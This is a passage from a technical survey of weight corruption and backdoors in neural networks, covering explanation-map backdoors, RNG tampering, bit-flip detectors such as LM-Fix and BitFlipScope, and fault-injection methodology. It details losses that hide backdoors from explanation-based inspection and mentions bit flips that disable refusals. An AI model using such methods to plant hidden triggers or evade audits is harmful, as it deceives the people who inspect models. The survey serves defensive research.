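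The smaller half of a layer's weights is very unlikely to land entirely in the first rows by chance. The probability is 1 in 12,870 for a layer with only 16 weights, and practically zero for a layer of realistic size. But the attack leaves the mean, variance and histogram of the weights unchanged. Grosse and colleagues also read the answers to 115 relevant questions about failing networks on programming forums. Only four of the questions received advice that could have exposed the attack, and three of those four were about networks with more obvious problems than the attack causes.

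Training also uses random numbers to order the examples, alter images and switch off units temporarily (dropout). *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines what an attacker could do by manipulating the software that generates these numbers. It cites earlier attacks that planted backdoors through the order of the training examples or random changes to images, and one that used dropout to make a network worse at chosen classes. These attacks can have effects similar to data poisoning, even though every stored example and label is correct.

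The attacker can tamper with the seed from which the random number generator starts, a library that the training software relies on, or the training software itself. Some seeds are easy to guess. Keras, a widely used library, starts by default from the fixed text "global_seed", and some privacy software uses the system clock. If an attacker knows the time to within ten seconds and the clock counts microseconds, there are only ten million seeds to try. Prabhu and colleagues describe a scenario in which a participant in shared training guesses the seed and recovers the noise meant to protect other people's data, which breaks privacy without changing any weights.

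Most of the frameworks Prabhu and colleagues examined check that a seed gives repeatable numbers, but don't test whether the numbers follow the right distribution. Such tests would help against a biased generator but would miss the rearranged initial weights, because a standard test like Kolmogorov–Smirnov measures only how often each value occurs, not the order. Prabhu and colleagues built a tool, RNGGuard, that finds the random functions in a program's source code and replaces insecure ones when the program runs. It slows the program moderately when it relies on checking the code, and a great deal when it also tests the numbers during the run.

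### Backdoors that control the explanation

People sometimes use explanation maps to look for backdoors, since a small patch that decides the prediction should stand out in the map. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can control the map as well as the prediction. They took a trained image classifier and continued training it on a mixture of ordinary images and images with a trigger, such as a small white square with a black border. For ordinary images, the training preserved the correct answer and the original map. For images with the trigger, it minimised one of three losses:

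- Simple fooling: λ D(h(x_t), E) + (1 − λ) C(x_t, y)
- Red herring: λ D(h(x_t), E) + (1 − λ) C(x_t, y*)
- Full disguise: λ D(h(x_t), h₀(x)) + (1 − λ) C(x_t, y*)

Here x_t is the image x with the trigger added, h(x_t) is the map of the network in training, and E is a false map that the attacker chose. D measures the difference between two maps, C is the classification loss, y is the correct label, y* is the attacker's label, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Simple fooling changes only the map. A red herring changes the prediction and makes the map highlight the wrong part of the image. Full disguise changes the prediction but keeps h₀(x), the map that the original network gave for the image without the trigger.

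Minimising D is difficult for gradient maps because the map is already a derivative of the network's output. Training therefore needs a second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere for a ReLU. To get around this, Noppel and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function during the extra training and put them back afterwards.

The original network, a ResNet20, reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. After the red-herring attack with a square as the false map, it reached between 91.6% and 91.8% on ordinary images but gave the attacker's answer for every image with the trigger. The trigger covered only 1.6% of the image. A network could also learn four triggers at once, each with its own false map, and keep more than 91% accuracy on ordinary images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not detect either attack.

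These attacks lie between poisoning and directed weight corruption. They use altered data, but they also need the term D, which rewards a false map and is absent from ordinary training. Noppel and colleagues assume that the attacker controls training, as an outside company that trains the model could. An intruder could also train the harmful network elsewhere and replace the original with it. Heo and colleagues used a similar loss without a trigger, so their false maps appeared for ordinary images, where an inspector could find them more easily.

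### Where the backdoor sits in the weights

Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, compared the weights of 36 attacked networks with the originals, layer by layer. They used rank correlation and centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 for matching layers. In networks with batch normalisation, the attack changed all layers slightly. The other layers changed more when the normalisation layers had no trainable values, and most when Kadir and colleagues removed the normalisation layers.

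A batch normalisation layer subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then applies two trained values, γ and β:

output = γ × (input − mean) / standard deviation + β

Kadir and colleagues conclude that the normalisation parameters γ and β encode much of the backdoor, so the other layers need to encode less of it. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that normalisation layers are highly sensitive.

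Their defence replaces batch normalisation when the network is in use and needs no further training. It drops γ and β and calculates each channel's mean and standard deviation from the images being processed. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 images with the trigger, for attacks in which D was the mean squared difference between maps. Map error is the mean squared difference between the attacked network's map and the original one. Relevance-CAM is a method related to Grad-CAM that uses layer-wise relevance propagation.

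| Attack and map | Map error, undefended | Map error, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red herring, gradient | 0.21 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.04 | 75% |
| Red herring, Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.01 | 84% |
| Red herring, Relevance-CAM | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 85% |
| Full disguise, gradient | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 41% |
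| Full disguise, Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Full disguise, Relevance-CAM | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 89% |

Without the defence, accuracy on these images was 10%, because the network gave the attacker's label every time. Full disguise has a low map error even without the defence, because it is designed to leave the map unchanged.

The defence works much less well for plain gradient maps. When the attack measured D by structural dissimilarity, (1 − SSIM)/2, the red-herring attack left an error of 0.50, meaning an SSIM of zero, and the defence lowered this only to 0.40. On images without the trigger, the defence raised the error from 0.22 to 0.40. On traffic signs, the full-disguise attack against gradient maps still succeeded for 57% of the images after the defence. Kadir and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the general instability of gradient maps.

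It is also unclear which part of the defence makes it effective. The defence removes γ and β, but it also replaces the stored means and standard deviations, which the attack may have altered too. The new statistics come from the current batch, so a prediction can depend on the other images in that batch. The defence works best with batches of more than five images.

An attacker who knows about the defence might leave the normalisation values alone and change only the other weights. When Kadir and colleagues tried this on an existing network, accuracy on ordinary images fell to 11.5%, which any test would reveal. But the attacks had success rates between 86% and 100% on networks that had no batch normalisation from the start, or had it without trainable values. The defence has nothing to replace in a network without batch normalisation, and most current language models use other kinds of normalisation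 instead.

### What a checksum can and can't detect

A checksum is a short number calculated from every bit of a file. With a good cryptographic checksum, changing even one bit practically always changes the result. If the developer calculates it for the trained weights θ and the user recalculates it later, comparing the two values will reveal any corruption a, even if it is small and doesn't reduce accuracy. The reference value has to be stored somewhere safe, because an attacker who can replace the model file could also replace a checksum saved beside it. The user also has to check the weights in memory, because a bit that flips after loading doesn't change the file on disk.

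None of this helps if the weights were already poisoned when the developer calculated the checksum, because every later check will confirm only that they haven't changed. A trusted copy doesn't help either, because it contains the same backdoor. The developer also can't work out what the checksum should have been, because two clean training runs that start from different random numbers end with different weights. Repeating the training with the same random numbers and software could expose tampering with the original run, but if the data are poisoned it would only reproduce the poisoned network. A checksum of the training data reveals changes made after it was calculated, but not bad examples that were already there when the developer collected the data.

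### Finding and repairing flipped bits

Recent tools for weight corruption go further than checksums by also repairing the damage. The rotation defence of Liu and Chen limits the harm from a flipped bit but doesn't detect it. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) detects flips by giving a language model a fixed test text and comparing the numbers in its final layer with values stored when the model was intact. Any difference counts as a fault, so the calculation has to be exactly repeatable.

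Single random bits were flipped in ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights, 500,000 times per model. The table gives the range across the models. The extra time is relative to the time a model takes to write an answer of up to 200 tokens, with a check after every answer.

| Length of test text (tokens) | Flips detected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
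| 200 | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits of a weight, where rounding can erase the change, and they had no meaningful effect on perplexity. A checksum would have caught these flips but not errors in the processor's cache, which LM-Fix can detect because it tests the calculation itself. In one 3-billion-weight model, LM-Fix also detected every tested attack that used 5 to 25 chosen flips to disable the model's refusals.

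To repair a fault, LM-Fix compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layers. The output column that differs identifies the wrong weight's column, and repeating the test with the table of weights rotated by 90 degrees identifies its row. LM-Fix then solves linear equations to recover the original value, treating the bits of each weight as a whole number to avoid rounding errors. The data stored for this take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory and allow LM-Fix to restore up to 50 weights per layer. According to Tahmasivand and colleagues, the repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

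Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, object that a fixed test text may not use every part of the model, and that an attacker who knows the text could exploit this. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the text might never reach a damaged expert. If a clean copy of the model is available, their tool compares the internal values of the two models block by block to find where they diverge. It then uses checksums to find the altered table of weights within that block, and compares individual weights only there. In their example, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Copying back the correct weights restored full accuracy in every case they tested.

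BitFlipScope can also search for damage without a clean copy. It multiplies the result F(h) that a transformer block adds to its input h by a factor α:

h_next = h + α F(h)

The tool scales each block in turn by factors α from 0.6 to 1.4 and adds up how much the loss changes. The loss hardly changes for a healthy block, but for a damaged one it rises when α is above 1 and falls when α is below 1, because a smaller factor suppresses the error. The tool then switches off the contribution of the block whose total stands out. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

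| Model | Before the flip | After the flip | After switching off the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

The remaining loss of 10 to 13 points comes from doing without a whole block. For this kind of search, Karamat and colleagues tested damage in only four blocks per model, apart from a few cases with two damaged blocks. They used an existing attack method to choose bits that would do serious harm. A typical random flip would cause a much weaker signal, though it would also need repair less urgently.

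A poisoned model may never have had a clean copy, and a search that doesn't need one would probably still miss a well-made backdoor. The search looks for a block that raises the loss on ordinary questions, and such a backdoor leaves that loss almost unchanged unless the questions happen to contain its trigger.

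## How these experiments are designed and judged

Some results in the previous sections seem to conflict only because the experiments differed in design, for example in how many bits they flipped.

A complete evaluation of random weight corruption has five steps:

1. Fix the trained model, the number format and the test inputs.
2. Choose the random operation, the weights it may hit and a range of sizes.
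3. Make many corrupted copies, each from its own random seed and each starting from the original weights.
4. Measure the predictions and the explanation maps on the same copies and the same inputs.
5. Repeat the measurements on the untouched model, on a model with only random weights, and on a model damaged by a directed attack of equal size.

The bit-flip studies described earlier leave out the maps in step 4.

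### Setting up the corruption

The untouched model has to give the same output every time, or ordinary variation will look like damage. Language models often pick the next token partly at random, so Huang and colleagues always took the most probable token instead. The untouched model must also go through the same conversions as the corrupted one. Wang, Larson and colleagues stored the attacked table of weights as 8-bit integers in both models, so that rounding would not count as damage from the flip.

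Results can depend heavily on which weights an attack can change. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026), up to 64 random flips spread over all the stored bits reduced four language models to chance accuracy in at most 12.5% of runs. That rose to at least 81.5% when the flips were limited to values stored in a more precise format than 8-bit integers, which hold less than 0.04% of the bits. Both attacks choose their flips at random, but the second is partly directed because it requires knowing where the more precise values are stored.

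Experiments should vary the size of the corruption from levels with no visible effect to levels that cause collapse. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight language models in several ways, including random noise and random deletion of weights. For each model, they searched for the amounts of noise and of deletion that lowered a calibration score to eight levels between 95% and 8% of its original value, using separate questions and seeds for this search. This allows a comparison of noise and deletion at the same overall damage. It can't show which does more harm per changed weight, because the procedure fixes the overall harm in advance.

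A random attack and a directed attack are equal in size if they flip the same number of bits from the same set or, when they add noise, if the noise has the same norm. Liu and Chen drew random and directed flips from the same set of bits, but in different numbers. All eight of their unprotected models passed the collapse threshold after 2 to 18 directed flips, whereas each random trial on Qwen2.5-7B flipped nearly 16 million bits. The directed attack is far stronger, but these figures don't measure its advantage at any one size.

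Liu and Chen handled two other comparisons well. They used the same 1,000 seeds for every defence, so each version of a model should have received the same pattern of flips. They also repeated the directed search for each defended model, because flips chosen for the undefended model could miss a defended model's weak points.

### What each prediction measure misses

A change in accuracy can understate how many answers changed, because new errors and new correct answers partly cancel out. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reports nearly 825 million runs of LeNet, a small digit classifier, each with one flipped bit in the image, the weights or the intermediate values. Accuracy fell from 98.05% to 97.99%, but about 0.15% of the answers changed. Roughly 0.10% became wrong, 0.04% became right, and 0.01% switched from one wrong digit to another.

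Agreement with the original model is the share of inputs that get the same answer before and after corruption. It counts all of these changes, but it also treats a corrected answer as damage. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, use a finer version for image classifiers. They call a fault "masked" if the output stays the same, "safe" if the confidence in the top class moves by less than 5%, and "unsafe" if the confidence moves further or the top class changes. A fault that raises the confidence in a correct answer from 90% to 96% is therefore unsafe.

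Accuracy is also hard to compare between tasks, because guessing does better on some than on others. Wang and Bagci correct for this by calculating how much of the accuracy above chance is left:

c = (a − κ) / (a₀ − κ)

where a is the accuracy after corruption, a₀ the original accuracy and κ the accuracy of guessing. The correction can reverse a ranking. When Huang and colleagues corrupted a weight before the model read the prompt, average accuracy fell by 1.93 points on school mathematics problems and by 1.66 points on yes-or-no questions. Guessing scores practically zero on the mathematics problems and 50% on the yes-or-no questions. After the correction, the models lost 3.2% of their ability on mathematics and 4.9% on yes-or-no questions. The largest loss of the three was on programming tasks, at 9.9%.

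Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once the scores were corrected for chance or compared within one answer format. Wang and Bagci count the study by Huang and colleagues among the reversals, citing losses of 12% to 24% for tasks with two options. However, those losses match the study's results for faults in calculations, and the reversal is smaller for corrupted weights.

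The correction also changes the interpretation of the earlier result that only one of 64 chosen flips halved the accuracy of Llama-2-7B. The intact model answered 47.1% of the four-option questions correctly, and guessing would score 25%, a relative loss of only 47%. A flip could therefore reduce the model to guessing without halving its accuracy. The damage was clearer in perplexity, which rose from about 8 to more than 1,000 for 61 of the 64 flips.

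A task can't show much damage if the model already does badly on it. Huang and colleagues found almost no effect on a two-option test in less common languages, where the intact models averaged 55.7%.

As the first section showed, the loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, but a few extreme cases can dominate the average loss. If a model assigns the correct answer a probability of one in ten billion, that example adds as much loss as 45 examples where the correct answer has a probability of 0.6.

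Perplexity grows exponentially with the average loss, so it exaggerates such cases further. The usual calculation also gives the model the correct preceding text at every step. It therefore doesn't test how mistakes build up when the model continues from its own output.

A fixed perplexity threshold doesn't suit every model. Liu and Chen chose 100 because all their intact models were below it. One of the vision-language models tested by Wang, Larson and colleagues had a perplexity of 178 on Wikipedia text before any flip, so it would already count as collapsed under this threshold.

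A model with corrupted weights can stop following the requested format before it stops producing correct answers. Wang and Bagci asked models to write each answer twice, separated by a comma. At moderate damage, 83% of the errors broke this format, and 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer. Counting such outputs as wrong exaggerates the loss of knowledge, but counting them as right misses failures that would matter to a program reading the output. Format errors and wrong answers should therefore be counted separately.

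A damaged model can still write fluently. When Wang and Bagci asked models for only the answer, just 0.2% of errors broke the format, and the wrong answers read normally. The models' confidence also fell more slowly than their accuracy. None of the warning signs they tested reliably predicted the loss of accuracy across models without questions with known answers.

### Which class the maps should explain

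An explanation map explains the score for one class, so researchers have to choose which class to explain when corruption changes the prediction. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" with the weights (2, 0) and "dog" with (0, 1.9). For the input (1, 1), the scores are 2 and 1.9, so the classifier predicts cat. If corruption raises the last weight from 1.9 to 2.1, the prediction changes to dog.

The prediction switches from cat to dog, so the gradient map for the predicted class changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2.1), even though the map for cat is unchanged and the map for dog has changed by only about a tenth. Comparing the maps of the predicted classes therefore mainly measures the switch in prediction.

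Comparing maps for a fixed class, usually the one the original model predicted, avoids this problem. But a user of the corrupted model would normally see the map for its new prediction, so a full report needs both comparisons.

An evaluation should also separate the inputs whose prediction changed from those whose prediction stayed the same. If map similarity is 0.9 for the 80% of inputs with unchanged predictions and 0.1 for the rest, the average of 0.74 describes neither group. The inputs with unchanged predictions are also not a random sample, because noise is less likely to change the prediction in clear-cut cases. As the noise grows, this group shrinks to the clearest cases, which can make the maps look more stable than they are. One remedy is to compare all noise levels using only the inputs whose prediction stays the same at every level.

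Another useful control changes the weights in a way that should not change the map. A catalogue of explanation metrics by DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes one such test. The test adds a constant to the inputs and adjusts the first layer's biases to cancel it, so the network's internal values and outputs stay the same.

In the two-weight classifier from the first section, adding 1 to both features changes the input from (2, 1) to (3, 2), and adding a bias of −0.02 keeps the score at 0.07. The gradient map is still (0.05, −0.03), but gradient times input changes from (0.10, −0.03) to (0.15, −0.06). According to the catalogue, a change like this shows unwanted sensitivity.

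### Why averages and a few seeds mislead

The OPT-125M trials showed that the mean is misleading when a few copies collapse and the rest are fine, but the median can mislead too. Suppose 95 of 100 corrupted copies have a perplexity of 30 and five have a perplexity of 1,000. The mean is 78.5, which is far from the perplexity of any copy, and the median is 30, which hides the failures. A report should give the median, the spread and the share of copies that collapse.

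A small experiment can easily miss collapses. In the 500-trial study of OPT-125M, 5.2% of trials collapsed. At that rate, the chance of seeing no collapse is 85% with three seeds and 59% (0.948¹⁰) with ten. A researcher would need 57 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Even 500 trials leave considerable uncertainty. For a collapse rate p̂ observed in n trials, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval

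(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval for 26 collapses in 500 trials runs from about 3.6% to 7.5%. One group of 100 consecutive seeds in the same study had five collapses, which is almost the same rate, but the interval from those 100 trials alone would be 2.2% to 11.2%.

If none of n trials collapses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true collapse rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With no collapses in 100 trials, that limit is about 3%.

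Seeds also matter when the model doesn't collapse. Wang and Bagci compared pairs of runs that had the same type and amount of random damage but different seeds. Accuracy on a given task and answer format differed between the two runs by a median of 11.7 percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two methods means little if each was run with only one seed.

Testing a corrupted copy on more images can't replace using more seeds. With 10,000 images, researchers can measure precisely how one copy performs, but they still have only one example of the corruption. If they test ten copies on 1,000 images each, they have ten examples, so the error bars should be based on a sample size of ten rather than 10,000.

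### How many faults to inject

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits, too many to flip one by one. Engineers therefore test a random sample, a method called statistical fault injection. Ruospo and colleagues use the formula

n = N / (1 + e² (N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, t is a constant (1.96 for 95% confidence), and p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. If p is unknown, 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest sample. For a 1% margin of error, a layer with 27,648 possible faults needs a sample of 7,128. A layer with 302 million needs 9,604, and larger populations need no more than that.

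The 1% margin applies to one estimate at a time. Ruospo and colleagues wanted an estimate for each layer, so they drew a separate sample from each. Pooling these samples without weighting each layer by its share of the possible faults would distort the overall estimate. In their version of LeNet, the first layer has 0.07% of the possible faults but supplies 24% of the sample.

The margin is also useless for very rare failures, such as the one fatal bit in 500 million estimated earlier for the 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B. A sample of 9,604 flips without a failure shows only that the rate is probably below 0.03%. Sampling each bit position separately helps for floating-point weights, because all the unsafe faults Ruospo and colleagues found were in the exponent.

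The formula also doesn't account for the choice of test images. To save time, Ruospo and colleagues used only 37 images for the digit classifier and seven for an object detector. With 37 images, a single changed answer moves accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* criticises such small test sets, including one of 26 images in earlier work on the same network, and uses all 10,000 MNIST test images.

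The type of fault also affects the measured failure rate. Ruospo and colleagues simulated stuck-at faults, which fix a bit permanently at 0 or at 1. For every bit, one of these two faults matches the value already stored, so half of all possible stuck-at faults change nothing. A bit flip always changes the weight, so a failure rate of 2% for stuck-at faults corresponds to 4% for bit flips.

### Simulated and physical faults

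Most of the experiments described so far edit the weights in software. Ruospo and colleagues distinguish this from two more realistic methods. In platform-based tests, researchers still introduce the fault in software but run the network on the actual device, such as a graphics card. In radiation tests, they expose the hardware to a particle beam instead of introducing faults in software.

In simulation, researchers can choose exactly which bit to flip, restore it afterward and repeat the test on thousands of images. *Edge AI Trustworthiness* reports that the bit flips tested both in simulation and on a programmable chip gave the same results, and that the simulation, run on a server farm, was several orders of magnitude faster.

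This agreement shows that a given flip has the same effect in both settings, but not that real faults hit bits with the probabilities a simulation assumes. A beam can strike registers and control circuits as well as weights, and researchers can't always tell which error caused a wrong answer. The electromagnetic pulse described in the first section set many neighbouring bits to one, which is different from flipping bits independently.

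Ruospo and colleagues do not consider software fault models very accurate. Numerical differences between machine-learning libraries can change the results, and error-correcting memory may repair faults that the simulation leaves in place. Faults in several bits are especially hard to represent because the number of possible patterns is practically unlimited. The choice of patterns can make a network look more fragile or more robust than it is.

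A simulation therefore estimates the damage if certain bits flip, but the actual risk also depends on how often they flip. Suppose a server suffers one uncorrected random flip a day in a model where one bit in 500 million is fatal. A flip would hit a fatal bit about once every 1.4 million years. On a low-voltage chip where millions of bits flip at a time, the same model could fail within a few dozen runs.

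### What the software measures

Several free tools automate parts of such an evaluation. Huang and colleagues built one of them, LLMFI, which flips bits in a language model's weights or computed values. The user chooses the layer, the bit and when to flip it, for example while the model reads the prompt or writes a particular token. In their main experiments, they ran ten fault injections per test question and compared the accuracy with that of the intact model. LLMFI increases running time by about 10% to 15%.

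*GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) presents a similar tool that can also disturb the attention parts of a transformer. The tool records accuracy, perplexity and running time. Howard calls the published examples a proof of concept, and they illustrate several of the problems above. One example adds noise to a film-review classifier, using 30 seeds per layer but only 50 reviews, so each review accounts for two percentage points of accuracy.

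Another experiment flips bits in GPT-2, an early language model, but only the fraction bits of the weights, not the dangerous exponent bits. Perplexity rose by a statistically significant amount for one of the ten layers tested. With ten independent tests at the 95% level, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time.

Quantus, a toolkit by Hedström and colleagues, scores explanation maps instead of predictions. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups of metrics. Faithfulness, localisation, robustness and complexity correspond to the four measures described earlier for NoiseGrad. The randomisation group includes the parameter randomisation test, and the axiomatic metrics check whether explanations satisfy formal rules such as completeness. To study how memory faults affect explanations, researchers would have to combine a tool like Quantus with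 a fault injector.

### A worked report for a hypothetical experiment

All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier for ten equally common classes stores one million weights as 8-bit integers. Researchers flip bits chosen at random from all eight million and test every corrupted copy on the same 2,000 images. They run the directed attack 20 times, each time using different images to choose the flips, and also create 20 networks whose weights are all random. A copy counts as collapsed if its accuracy is below 20%.

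Map similarity is the rank correlation between signed gradient maps, all computed for the class that the untouched model predicted. The agreement and similarity figures are medians over the corrupted copies of the model.

| Hypothetical results | Untouched | 80 random flips | 800 random flips | 80 directed flips | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies tested | 1 | 500 | 500 | 20 | 20 |
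| Median accuracy | 92.0% | 91.9% | 91.2% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Mean accuracy | 92.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| Collapsed copies | 0 | 2 (0.4%) | 20 (4.0%) | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) |
| 95% interval for the collapse rate | not applicable | 0.1–1.4% | 2.6–6.1% | 84–100% | 84–100% |
| Same answer as the untouched model | 100% | 98.9% | 95.7% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Map similarity, answer unchanged | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
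| Map similarity, answer changed, fixed class | not applicable | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Map similarity, answer changed, new class | not applicable | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

With 800 random flips, the median accuracy is 0.8 points below the original, while the mean is 4.5 points lower because 20 copies failed almost completely. When the prediction changed, the maps for the new class had a similarity of 0.27. This is largely due to the switch to another class, since the maps for the original class still have a similarity of 0.66.
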